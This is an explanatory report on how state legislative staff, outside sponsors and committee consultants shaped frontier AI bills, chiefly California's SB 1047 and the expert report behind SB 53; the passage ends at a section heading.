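# US state legislative staff and the drafting of frontier AI bills

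## How state bills are drafted and who staffs the legislatures

A frontier AI bill places duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models, usually to prevent catastrophic harm. Congress has not passed one. California and New York each enacted one, and Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, becoming the third state to do so according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

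A bill's author, the legislator who leads it, works with several kinds of staff. Personal staff, such as a chief of staff or a legislative director, work for that one legislator. Committee consultants are subject experts who work for a committee, analyse the bills that come to it and propose amendments. Lawyers in a drafting office put bills into legal form. People outside the legislature can also supply the idea or the wording, and it is hard to tell from the published bill which of these people wrote it.

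### From idea to introduced bill

Only California's 120 legislators, 80 in the Assembly and 40 in the Senate, can author bills, so a group with an idea for a law has to pitch it to one of them, as Capitol Weekly, a Sacramento news outlet, explains in its account of a bill's life cycle. Some groups bring only an idea, while others bring finished statutory language.

In California, a bill's sponsor is the person or group that brings the idea for it. This causes confusion outside the state, because in Congress and New York the sponsor is the legislator whose name is on the bill. Calling the legislator the "author" in every state and the California group the "outside sponsor" keeps the two apart. The California Office of Legislative Counsel's *Glossary* defines a sponsor more broadly, as whoever "develops a measure and advocates its passage". That includes legislators, so an author can be the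 sponsor of his or her own bill.

Once a legislator agrees to author the bill, the legislator's personal staff take it on. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*, Micheli (2024) lists what they do even when an outside sponsor brought the text: they fill in the committee's background papers, write talking points, look for supporters, deal with opponents, answer the press and lobby other members' staff. Micheli, himself a Sacramento lobbyist, offers the list as an answer to critics who think that sponsors run these bills and that legislators' aides do not fully understand them. It is a fair answer about how much work the aides do, but nearly everything on the list concerns moving a bill along, and very little concerns choosing the words. Micheli adds that the author's fact sheet usually names the outside sponsor, as do most policy committee analyses, so a reader can generally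 find out who brought a bill, but not necessarily who wrote a given clause.

The text then goes to California's Office of Legislative Counsel. The clerks of both houses process bills and amendments only if they are in "Legislative Counsel form", so every proposal has to pass through this office, whoever wrote it first. The office has about 80 attorneys who draft and advise, according to its recruitment page, *Rewarding Legal Careers*, and they prepare virtually every measure the legislature considers.

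A request to one of these attorneys can range from a goal for the bill to its complete text. The attorney first asks the legislator or the aide what the bill is for, then researches existing state and federal law, comparable laws in other states and any model or uniform act. The attorney works out which of California's 29 codes the bill should amend, outlines it, and often writes several drafts, checking definitions, cross-references and constitutional problems. More important for the question of authorship, a legislator may ask the attorney to work from an interest group's draft, according to Capitol Weekly's *Legislative Counsel*, also by Micheli. According to the same article, the attorney may also start from another state's law, and may talk directly to people outside government whom the legislator has authorised to call. At the busiest times of the session, the attorney has less than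 a day to do all of this.

The drafting attorney can move provisions, adjust wording to match the rest of the codes, and warn of legal obstacles, but may not add their own policy ideas or give political advice. A legislator can even tell the attorney to leave the wording alone. According to Micheli (2023), in *What Lobbyists Should Know about Drafting Bills and Amendments*, this happens when the language is a compromise that interested parties have carefully worked out. Legislative Counsel therefore formally "drafts" every California bill, but an outside group may have written nearly all of the text.

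When the attorneys return the draft, the legislator reviews it. The people who proposed the idea may also check that it contains the provisions they want in the correct form, which the California State Assembly's public guide describes as an ordinary part of the process. Little of this enters the public record, because the attorneys have an attorney-client relationship with each member, and their drafts, opinions and memoranda are not public records unless the member releases them or the legislature's rules provide otherwise. Information about what happened to a bill before its introduction therefore comes largely from what the participants choose to disclose.

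The office also writes a digest, which appears on the first page of the printed bill and summarizes how the bill would change current law. At the end of the digest, the office adds a note marking whether the bill has a fiscal effect, which determines whether it must later go to a fiscal committee.

An author who doesn't have a bill's full text ready by the introduction deadline can introduce a placeholder. A spot bill makes a trivial change to a code section so that it can be amended later on the same subject. An intent bill states a goal without full legal text, and an author can use it to invite comment before anyone drafts that text.

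CalMatters, a nonprofit news organisation, counted nearly 5,000 bills in California's two-year session of 2023 and 2024, or about 60 for each of the 80 lawyers who draft them, before amendments. The load has since fallen somewhat, because legislative leaders cut the number of bills each member may introduce in a two-year session to 35, from 50 in the Assembly and 40 in the Senate. Capitol Weekly's *Bill Volume of California legislative committees* lists 2,397 bills introduced in 2025, and its *Chart of 2026 bill volume of California legislative committees* lists 1,846 in 2026, for a total of 4,243, or 53 per lawyer. Introduced bills are only part of the work, though. In 2023 Micheli put the average at over 8,000 requests for bills and over 10,000 for amendments each session, or about 225 requests per lawyer. A drafter with that caseload can check form and catch legal errors, but has little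 time to become expert in how developers train and test AI models.

### Committees, the floor and the governor

The author introduces the bill at the desk of his or her house, where it gets a number. The house's Rules Committee assigns it to a policy committee, or to two if its subject falls under both. A committee cannot hear the bill until 30 days after it is introduced and printed.

From then on the committee controls the bill, and the most important staff member is the committee's consultant, who researches the legal and policy issues and writes an analysis for the members before the hearing. According to a public guide from the California State Senate, the analysis covers current law, what the bill would do, the background, and any questions the consultant has about it, and it typically lists supporters and opponents. Legislators tend to rely on these analyses because they cannot be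 experts in everything. The consultant cannot vote on the bill or formally amend it. The bill's author can propose an author's amendment, which can go in before the hearing if the chair approves, and another member can propose a hostile amendment against the author's wishes. Either kind has to go back to Legislative Counsel.

A bill's author has good reason to accept the amendments that committee consultants suggest, because the chair they work for can decline to schedule the bill for a hearing. CalMatters found that of the 2,403 bills that died in the 2023–24 session, only 25 failed because a majority voted no, while 668 died because a committee chair never brought them up for a hearing.

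A bill that costs the state money goes next to the house's fiscal committee, the Appropriations Committee. Its members and analysts are supposed to consider cost, not policy, but leaders also use the committee to dispose of bills they would like to avoid. Twice a year, according to CalMatters, it decides in one sitting on the hundreds of bills in its suspense file, which holds any bill expected to cost more than $50,000 from the general fund or $150,000 from a special fund, along with some that are only politically awkward. In 2023–24, 1,045 bills died on the suspense file, more than in any other way. Here too, an author may have to give up part of the text to save the rest.

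On the floor, the bill needs 41 votes in the Assembly or 21 in the Senate. Floor staff prepare a new analysis describing the latest amendments. Members can still amend the bill, but the changes must relate to its original subject. People in Sacramento use the word "hijack" for amendments that replace a bill's contents with provisions on a different subject, with or without the author's permission. The bill then crosses to the second house and goes through committees again, where different consultants read it. If the second house amends it, the first must agree to the changes, or a conference committee with three members from each house negotiates a single version. The Assembly's guide warns that conference meetings late in a session come at short notice and are easy to miss, and it advises people following a bill to keep in close contact with the author's staff. Micheli's *Statistics from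 the 2025 Legislative Session* reports that one bill went through 13 rounds of amendment, the most that year.

The bill finally goes to the governor, who ordinarily has 12 days to sign it, veto it or let it become law without a signature, and longer if it passed at the end of a session. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The governor can strike out items of spending but cannot otherwise edit the bill at this stage. If the governor's staff want different wording, they have to get it into the text through the author while the legislature can still amend the bill. They can use Legislative Counsel for this, since it is the governor's lawyer as well as the legislature's. If the office gives the governor an opinion on a pending bill, it must also send copies to the author.

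### How New York differs

New York's drafting office is the Legislative Bill Drafting Commission, headed by two commissioners whom the leaders of the two houses jointly appoint. The New York State Senate's *Duties of the commission* lists its legal duties. At the request of a member or committee, it must "draft or aid in drafting or examine" bills, so its work can range from writing a bill to proofreading one. It must also advise on whether a proposal is constitutional and consistent with other law.

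In at least one senator's office, the commission's work was closer to proofreading. In a newsletter to constituents, *On the Importance of being Earnest... About Bill Drafting*, Funke (2019) described how the senator's personal staff wrote a full draft or an outline and sent it to the commission. The lawyers there checked that it amended the right sections and had the definitions it needed, then returned a formal draft, which the office revised until it was satisfied. The office also wrote a memorandum to explain and justify the bill. California has no exact counterpart to this memorandum. The best-known explanation of a bill there is the consultant's analysis, which comes from outside the author's office.

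Rich Funke, then a state senator, praised the commission's lawyers but gave examples of errors they missed. One bill was meant to require the Long Island Power Authority to notify customers of hearings on rate increases, but it amended the Public Service Law, which does not apply to that authority. Its author had to pull it from the floor to fix it. According to its memorandum, another bill applied to county governments, but the bill itself did not cover them. If staff and drafting lawyers miss errors like these in utility bills, they are hardly less likely to miss them in a definition of a frontier model.

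New York's legislative leaders and governor also have more formal power. NYACP's *How a Bill Become a Law in New York State*, a guide from a physicians' group, explains that the Senate majority leader and the Assembly speaker chair their houses' Rules Committees, and that all other committees send their bills there near the end of a session. The governor and state departments can start their own legislation, known as program bills. Before signing a bill, the governor can also agree with its author to change it through a later bill, called a chapter amendment.

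### The size of the staffs

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) has counted legislative staff periodically since 1979. Its most recent census, in 2021, found more than 33,000, including those in the territories. New York, California and Pennsylvania together employed 8,026 of them, nearly a quarter. The national total peaked in 1996 and has declined gradually since, falling only about 1 percent between 2015 and 2021. Legislatures have also shifted from seasonal to permanent employees. Staff hired only for the session fell from 37 percent of the total in 1979 to 15 percent in 2021.

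NCSL sorts legislatures into three classes by legislators' time, their pay and the size of the staff. In full-time legislatures, members spend at least 80 percent of a full-time job on the work, and most can live on their pay. In hybrid legislatures, members spend more than two thirds of a full-time job and usually need other income. In part-time legislatures, they spend about half, for low pay and with a small staff. NCSL's *Full- and Part-Time Legislatures* (2021) also has a "lite" grade within the full-time and part-time classes for less extreme states.

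Staff per legislator follows the same order. *The State of State Legislatures*, a 2022 report by State Innovation Exchange, an organisation for progressive state legislators, draws on NCSL data and gives averages of 7.9 in full-time legislatures, 4.6 in hybrid ones and 1.7 in part-time ones. The figure for Congress is 36.7 per member. That number probably uses a broad definition of staff, because NCSL puts total congressional staff at around 15,000, or about 28 per member. Either figure is more than three times the average for full-time state legislatures.

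Class averages hide much of the variation between states. NCSL's census groups states into size bands, and dividing the ends of a state's band by its number of seats gives a rough per-seat range for that state. The bill counts for New York, Illinois and Tennessee come from FiscalNote (2026), a company that sells legislative tracking. Its list of the 15 busiest states does not include Nebraska or Utah.

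| State | Class | Staff in session, 2021 | Seats | Staff per legislator | Bills introduced, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Full-time | 2,000–3,000 | 120 | 17–25 | 1,846 |
| New York | Full-time | 2,000–3,000 | 213 | 9–14 | 5,326 |
| Illinois | Full-time lite | 1,000–2,000 | 177 | 6–11 | 3,022 |
| Nebraska | Hybrid | 100–299 | 49 | 2–6 | Not in top 15 |
| Tennessee | Hybrid | 300–499 | 132 | 2–4 | 2,454 |
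| Utah | Part-time lite | 100–299 | 104 | 1–3 | Not in top 15 |

By this measure, California has at least twice as many staff per legislator as the average full-time legislature, and perhaps ten times as many as Utah. If legislators turned to outsiders for bill text only because they had too few staff, California's legislators would be expected to do so least.

No census counts how many legislative staff cover AI or how many other subjects they handle, the figures that matter most for a frontier AI bill. Most legislative employees never work on the text of any bill. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Staff Salaries* (2026) lists roughly 1,200 names alphabetically over 31 pages, as of August 31. Of the 39 people on the first page, 13 are chiefs of staff, legislative directors or legislative assistants in members' Capitol offices, and four of them are also the member's scheduler. Only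 one person is a consultant to a policy committee, the arts and entertainment committee. The rest include seven student interns, seven people who run or staff district offices, a warehouse assistant and an accounts clerk. One page of an alphabetical list is a crude sample, but the other pages have much the same mix.

The aides who handle bills must divide all of state policy among themselves. California's 4,243 bills for 2025 and 2026 come to about 35 per legislator, so the average office had close to the maximum. If a legislative director and two assistants share the work, each steers about a dozen bills, on subjects from water rights to school meals, while also advising the member on how to vote on other legislators' bills. An aide may have only spare hours for an AI bill, even if it is the hardest of the dozen.

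Committees are smaller and more specialised. The California State Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection is the Assembly committee closest to AI, and its *Committee Staff* page lists three consultants, a secretary and one visiting science fellow. Capitol Weekly's chart for 2026 shows 93 first referrals to that committee, or 31 per consultant, which is manageable compared with the 299 that went to the Assembly's health committee. (The chart's totals exceed the number of bills introduced that year, so it probably covers both years of the session.) These three consultants are about the closest the Assembly has to a standing AI policy staff, and they also cover data privacy and consumer protection.

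Staff cover the widest range of subjects at the fiscal stage. California's *Senate Appropriations Committee Staff Assignments* for 2026 gives one analyst the bills from three policy committees: Judiciary, Public Safety, and Privacy, Digital Technologies and Consumer Protection. The chart lists 519 first referrals for the three committees, only 30 of them from the digital technologies committee.

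## California's SB 1047 and the advocacy groups that helped write it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was the first frontier AI bill to reach a US governor. Its author, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses had passed it by the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The bill had three outside sponsors, and critics alleged that one of them had really written it. The working drafts remain private, but several of the people involved gave long interviews, so the history of the text is easier to follow than for most bills.

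### From dinners and salons to an intent bill

Wiener started from conversations about AI safety rather than a group's finished text. In the podcast interview *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), he recalled that people he trusted, some of them AI lab employees and some startup founders, asked him to talk about the subject. He went to a series of dinners and salons with them. They were excited about the technology but worried that the public was relying on non-binding pledges from the labs. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported the bill and drew partly on anonymous sources in the campaign for it, the author's former girlfriend also went to a state senator's office to explain AI risk. Months later, she heard that he was thinking hard about how to help. In *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill,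 SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024), Wiener said he had begun work about a year and a half earlier, which puts the start in early 2023.

In September 2023 Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 294, an intent bill. His office described the planned legislation in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. Companies that trained models using more than a certain amount of computing power would have to disclose which dangers they tested for and what they would do if they found warning signs. A reviewing body would assess the disclosures, and developers who failed to take precautions would be liable for the resulting harm. Cloud providers would have to check who was renting enough computing power to train such a model. The state would also set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster in its university system for researchers and small developers, which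 built on a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud.

The press release mentions consultation with "a broad array of experts in industry and academia" but names only one organisation, the Alignment Research Center, a research group founded by Paul Christiano. In a statement for the release, Christiano argued that labs should have "clear policies for looking for early warning signs of dangerous capabilities", which is close to the framework's central idea. Some outside experts had therefore contributed to the outline before any outside sponsor joined.

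SB 294 attracted very little comment. Wiener says he texted the link to venture capitalists, senior people at technology companies and others, including some he expected to dislike it, and heard almost nothing. He says he also sent out a draft before introducing SB 1047, and that some recipients called it reasonable but later opposed it. He has declined to name them, so outsiders cannot check that part of his account. But SB 294 was public, and anyone could have responded to it in the roughly five months before the full bill appeared.

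### The three outside sponsors

Nathan Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. In August 2024 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the sponsors got involved after the intent bill, when Wiener was looking for organisations to turn the outline into detailed legislation. Wiener contacted the Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, and they put what Calvin called "additional technical meat on the bones".

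Senator Scott Wiener's office announced the full bill in February 2024 in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. No existing model had needed that many, and President Biden had used the same threshold in an executive order the previous October. In the version that went to the bill's first policy committee, before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, make sure it could be shut down, and write a safety protocol describing the tests the developer would run. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that someone could use it to cause a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Developers also had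 to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

A developer could have avoided most of these duties by certifying that the model had no such dangerous capability. A new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology would have received the certifications and issued guidance, and the Attorney General could have sued. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, required cloud providers to identify their largest customers, and created CalCompute. The division would also have advised the Legislature on AI bills when asked, giving legislators a technical adviser inside state government.

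Much of this was already in SB 294, an outline that Wiener has described as largely consistent with SB 1047. The sponsors turned its page or two of goals into definitions, procedures and deadlines.

The Action Fund's role is the best documented. Its parent, the Center for AI Safety, is a technical research nonprofit known for a one-sentence statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. On The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, a podcast episode from May 2024, Calvin said that the Center created the Action Fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept sending it inquiries. It wanted an organisation that could do more direct policy work than a charity can. A lobbyist has an interest in saying that legislators came to him first, but the bill's critics accept this account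 and have used it as evidence themselves. If this account is right, a senator in one of the country's best-staffed legislatures sought outside technical help, and a new advocacy group was created partly to provide it.

Calvin also said that the sponsors gave technical advice and commented on the wording of amendments, while Wiener and his legislative director were closely involved and made the final decisions. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he contrasted Wiener with legislators who leave the details of their bills to their staff and outside groups. The legislative director is the only member of Wiener's personal staff whom Calvin singled out.

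The influence of Encode Justice, a youth organisation founded by Sneha Revanur, is harder to identify in the bill's text. Revanur welcomed the "youth input embedded in this landmark bill" when Wiener introduced it, but did not say which provisions came from that input. In its letters to the committees, the group summarised the duties on testing and cybersecurity without claiming credit for any particular clause. Its clearest contribution was political. Astral Codex Ten quotes Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposed the bill, crediting the group with recruiting more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to support it.

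Economic Security California Action works on economic policy and joined the bill out of concern about market power. Astral Codex Ten credits the group with the idea of CalCompute and guesses that it was combined with the safety proposals in a deal. The dates make this doubtful, because CalCompute was already in SB 294 and, by Calvin's account, the sponsors joined later. Either the group was advising Wiener earlier than Calvin suggests or the blog is wrong about the idea's origin.

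The rule on prices is more likely to have been the group's own contribution. Wiener's office did not mention one when it described SB 294, but the February bill required cloud providers and frontier developers to publish uniform prices and banned unfair discrimination between customers. Economic Security California Action, the sponsor that argued for the rule, told legislators in a letter that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled both cloud computing and large models, and could offer better deals to businesses they had a stake in. The clause was added at about the time the group became involved, though nobody has said on the record that the group wrote it.

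### What the committee consultants changed

Once the bill was in print, its most visible edits came from committee staff. The Senate Judiciary Committee heard it on April 2, 2024, and the committee's consultant wrote a 38-page analysis (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). Dozens of AI bills were moving through the Legislature that spring, and the consultant wanted them to share one definition of artificial intelligence. SB 1047's definition was nearly the same as the one in the European Union's AI Act. Working with Wiener and others, the committee replaced it with a version that took the phrase "engineered or machine-based system" from a federal standards agency and most of the rest from international definitions.

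The consultant also noticed that the drafters had meant to delete the words "in 2024" from the definition of a covered model in an earlier round of amendments but had left them in. Wiener agreed to remove them. The bill also covered smaller models if they performed as well as the largest ones on "benchmarks commonly used" to judge them, and the consultant asked who would decide which benchmarks those were. The consultant also warned that developers might struggle to interpret the bill's standards because so many of them used the word "reasonable". Wiener promised to keep working on both problems. The consultant suggested giving the state more oversight too, perhaps through mandatory outside audits, and quoted a Future of Life Institute letter that proposed them. The institute, a nonprofit, supported the bill but did not sponsor it.

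The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, and it went to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). Two committee staff members, Slater Sharp and Josh Tosney, prepared the analysis for the hearing on June 18. They left the general case for regulation to the Senate's analysis and focused on rewriting the bill. Their public analysis ends with about 15 pages of the bill's text with the changes marked.

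Sharp and Tosney's biggest change was to remove the exemption for developers who certified that a model was safe. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that the exemption was a catch-22, because a developer had to judge the model before training it but could not test it until it was trained. In April the Senate consultant had dismissed a similar complaint as a misreading, because a developer that could not vouch for the model in advance could still train it with safeguards in place. Sharp and Tosney found the Chamber's point persuasive, but their solution required every covered developer to meet the full duties, which the Chamber is very unlikely to have wanted.

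The consultants also found several loopholes. The bill exempted "derivative" models from most of its requirements, and its definition of a derivative included an unmodified copy. A developer could train a dangerous model, copy it to other machines and treat the copy as exempt. Another clause required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The consultants looked the word up in a dictionary and worried that a court might read it as a duty only to try, so they changed the clause to a plain prohibition.

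Under the bill, the original developer stayed responsible for a model until someone else had retrained it with nearly a third as much computing power as its original training. Sharp and Tosney doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of retraining. They compared a leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models learn from) for GPT-4's original training with OpenAI's guidance that as few as 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, could begin to change a model's behaviour. Their amendments let the Frontier Model Division revise the computing thresholds from 2027, put a five-member board above it, and made outside audits compulsory from 2028.

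Although the sponsors had technical experts, and lawyers in the Office of Legislative Counsel had put every version into legal form, the copying loophole stayed in the bill through the Senate, and committee staff later closed it. Wiener accepted the package and promised further work on the board, whistleblower protections, the enforcement rules and where CalCompute would be housed.

### Did the Center for AI Safety write it "in all but name"?

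In July 2024 Pirate Wires, an online technology and politics publication, ran an article in which Brandon Gorrell wrote that the Action Fund, a lobbying affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, had written the bill "in all but name". In a newsletter version of the same story, *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* (2024), Gorrell made the milder claim that the group "helped draft" it. In August, Ball wrote in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that the Center for AI Safety itself, a research nonprofit, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, had "drafted the bill in all but name".

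Ball and Gorrell both relied on Calvin, quoting his explanation on The Cognitive Revolution of why the Action Fund existed. Ball was also a guest on that episode. Gorrell included Calvin's statement that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions, which Ball left out. Gorrell's other evidence about Hendrycks was that he posted a detailed defence of the bill shortly after its introduction and testified for it on July 2. This shows that Hendrycks knew the bill well and campaigned for it, but does not show that he helped draft it.

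The narrower claim, that Hendrycks wrote the first draft, traces to Ball's sentence, for which Ball cited no document or participant. It resurfaced in reader comments on Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional. One reader called Hendrycks "heavily involved", and another replied that Hendrycks had no part in drafting SB 294 and little in the sponsors' later work. Neither gave evidence. The denial fits Calvin's account of when the sponsors joined, but that account doesn't quite settle the matter, because Wiener was in touch with the Center before the Action Fund existed and may have asked for its views informally.

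Descriptions that credit Wiener alone are no more reliable. Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*, described the bill as "written by" Wiener and then revised after consultation with nearly every faction in AI. A March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article on the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, describes it as "authored by" Wiener, meaning only that he led it. Wiener said after the veto that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted it. Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, concedes that many of its specifics came from the three sponsors.

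These accounts make it very likely that the sponsors supplied much of the technical text between September 2023 and February 2024. The Action Fund is the most likely source of the safety provisions. Only the drafts, which nobody has released, would show how much of the text the group wrote and how much came from Wiener's legislative director, Legislative Counsel or the other sponsors. Calvin's point about final decisions does not refute the critics, because a legislator can approve every word of a text that someone else wrote. But the phrase "in all but name" leaves out the framework that existed before the sponsors arrived, and two committee staffs had substantially changed the text by the time Gorrell used the phrase.

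More broadly, Ball argued that groups linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk, dominated early AI policy work because "they were the only ones who showed up". The Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, which had also supported housing groups allied with Wiener. In Washington, Senate leaders had invited more than 150 people with competing views to a series of forums. Ball thought California legislators had made no comparable effort to hear competing views, and had produced a bill that would gradually eliminate frontier models with openly released weights.

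Wiener rejects the charge of secrecy, and he can point to the public intent bill and the texts he sent to likely critics. He and Ball seem to agree that few people outside the AI safety community engaged early on. Ball thinks Wiener should have sought them out, while Wiener thinks he did and they were busy. This suggests that inviting comment is a weak check on a bill's sponsors, because the people a law will burden may not read it closely until it looks likely to pass. It does not show that the bill was bad or that its sponsors acted improperly.

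The conflict-of-interest charge concerned Gray Swan, an AI safety company that Hendrycks had co-founded and that launched publicly in July 2024. Gorrell argued that SB 1047 would create demand for products like Gray Swan's, so Hendrycks could profit from a law he had helped shape. Hendrycks replied that the bill's audits would check whether developers had done what they said they would, much as an accounting firm might, and that Gray Swan had no plans to offer them. He described himself as an adviser with no role in any such work. Gorrell pointed out that Hendrycks was listed on the company's website as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor", and that one of its products could collect the kind of test data auditors would need.

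Hendrycks then announced that he would divest. Astral Codex Ten puts the equity he gave up at about $20 million. The bill's history also weakens part of the charge, because the sponsors' early text called for outside audits only "as appropriate", and the Assembly consultants made them compulsory. But the bill had always required developers to test their models, and they might well have bought tools to do so. While he held the shares, Hendrycks did have a financial interest in a bill that his organisation's affiliate was sponsoring.

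### The August amendments

By then AI companies were asking for changes. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, sent a letter offering to support the bill if Wiener amended it. According to Calvin, the company was neutral at that point, though many people took the letter as opposition. Wiener credited GitHub, the code-hosting company, with constructive comments. He said earlier objections from open-source developers had led him to clarify that a developer need not be able to shut down copies of a model it no longer controls.

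On August 15 he announced a large package of amendments. The public explanation came from a sponsor. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* listed the changes days before the Legislature updated the bill's text. The table compares three of the changes with the version Sharp and Tosney produced in June.

| Subject | June 2024 | After August 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | The safety protocol "provides reasonable assurance that the developer will not produce" a model posing an unreasonable risk | The developer must take "reasonable care", with the quality of its protocol and of its investigation of risks among the factors |
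| Regulator | Frontier Model Division, "under the direct supervision of the Board" of five members | No division; the Government Operations Agency takes over its three main tasks, and the board grows to nine |
| Prices | A "transparent, uniform, publicly available price schedule" for models and computing clusters | Deleted |

The removal of the Frontier Model Division is the change most clearly traceable to a company. Ten days earlier, in the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Wiener had said that Anthropic proposed it and that he was "not wedded" to the division. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic doubted whether a state could find the money and technical talent to run a new regulator, and he thought the concern was reasonable. He also said that California had a record budget deficit, and that a new office counted against the bill in the Appropriations Committee. It is impossible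 to say which reason mattered more. Two months before the removal, the Assembly's consultants had given the division new powers and a board to supervise it, and the board stayed in the bill after the division was removed.

It is less clear who asked for "reasonable care". Calvin's overview gives reasons for the change but doesn't name anyone. Under the old wording, the developer's protocol had to give some assurance about the result, though the bill specified that this did not mean certainty. Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, depends on whether the developer took the precautions that a reasonable person would have taken. A developer that took them would probably have met the new standard even if its model later caused a disaster. Calvin argued that developers owed this duty under existing law and that the bill would remind them of it. Wiener's office had already used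 the phrase in its February press release, which said that developers must "take reasonable care" to prevent serious harm, even though the bill then set a different test.

SB 1047's pricing rule was removed after startups and larger companies complained that it would have unintended consequences. It was the provision most closely tied to Economic Security California Action, which continued to sponsor the bill.

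One amendment in the package moved CalCompute from the Department of Technology to the University of California, as Wiener had promised the Assembly committee in June. The committee influenced this change more than any company did. It returned CalCompute to the public university system, where SB 294 had originally placed it.

Calvin estimated that the amendments included a good fraction of what Anthropic wanted, sometimes in a different form. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic eventually came to favor the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

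### The veto

In his veto message, Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The computing threshold he was criticising had been part of the plan since SB 294, a year earlier, and by September it was too late to change it.

In his office's statement *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's input "during the legislative process when there was time to make changes to the bill". If that is accurate, Newsom contributed little or nothing to the wording of a bill that needed his approval, while advocacy groups, committee consultants and at least one AI company all changed it. Newsom also announced a group of experts to advise on AI safety rules, and Wiener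 said he would work with it the following year.

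## The expert report that shaped California's SB 53

On September 29, 2024, the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three experts to help California develop "workable guardrails" for AI. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024) named Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, UC Berkeley's dean of computing. They led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its report in June 2025. Three weeks later, Wiener expanded his new bill, SB 53, to include many of the report's recommendations, and the bill became law that autumn.

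### How the group wrote its report

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie led the writing of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report credits 23 people, including its three leaders, five senior advisers and a writing and editing group of 13. All of them came from Stanford, Berkeley or Carnegie, and they took part as individual scholars, not as representatives of their institutions. None was listed as a legislator or legislative aide.

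In December 2024, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models promised a draft report, a round of public comment, and a final report for the governor and the Legislature (*Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2024). The draft came out on March 18, 2025. The group named 24 outside reviewers, including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who led an international report on AI safety, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist.

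The public had three weeks to comment on the draft report. According to The AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*, the working group collected comments through an online form with five questions. It received more than 60 submissions, at least a quarter each from academia, business and nonprofits. The group summarised them without naming the respondents, although some, such as the nonprofit Fathom, published their own comments.

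The final report, released on June 17, added new evidence of risk, much of it from AI companies' own tests. It criticised thresholds based on computing power more strongly, and gave more attention to models that a company uses internally and to whistleblowers who are not employees. It attributed the revisions to the comments, further review and the pace of change in AI, but did not give the reason for each one.

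### What the academics recommended

The report's slogan is "trust but verify". Bommasani and colleagues argued that developers know far more about their models than anyone else does, so the state should require them to disclose more and make it easier for others to check what they disclose. They cited a 2024 index of 14 major developers, whose average scores were 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects after release. They wanted more disclosure on five subjects: where training data comes from, safety practices, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), testing before release, and how people use the models afterwards.

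The group argued that disclosure alone would not be enough because developers do not fully understand the risks themselves. Independent researchers could find problems that a company's staff and paid contractors miss, but companies' terms of service often forbid such research, and researchers who do it anyway risk a ban or a lawsuit. The group proposed a safe harbor, meaning legal protection for good-faith research like that given to people who test computer security.

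The academics pointed to a gap in existing whistleblower law, which mostly protects people who report lawbreaking. A company that releases a model in violation of its own safety policy may not have broken any law. They suggested that policymakers consider protecting a wider range of good-faith reports. They also discussed covering contractors, which would improve accountability but cost developers more, and left the question open.

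The group drew on incident reporting in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. Under its proposal, developers would have to report certain harms, and users could report them voluntarily. The group recommended that the list of harms start narrow, so that important reports don't get lost among trivial ones, and that the agency receiving the reports share them with other agencies that have the relevant expertise. It warned that such a system works only if agencies have enough staff to read the reports.

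The last major subject was which developers a law should cover. The computing power used in training is easy to estimate in advance but a poor guide to risk, so the academics advised using it at most as a first filter. They also advised against generic measures of company size, because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had shown that a small firm could build an influential model. They recommended that lawmakers be able to replace the chosen measure later, as well as adjust its threshold.

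### A narrow bill that waited for the report

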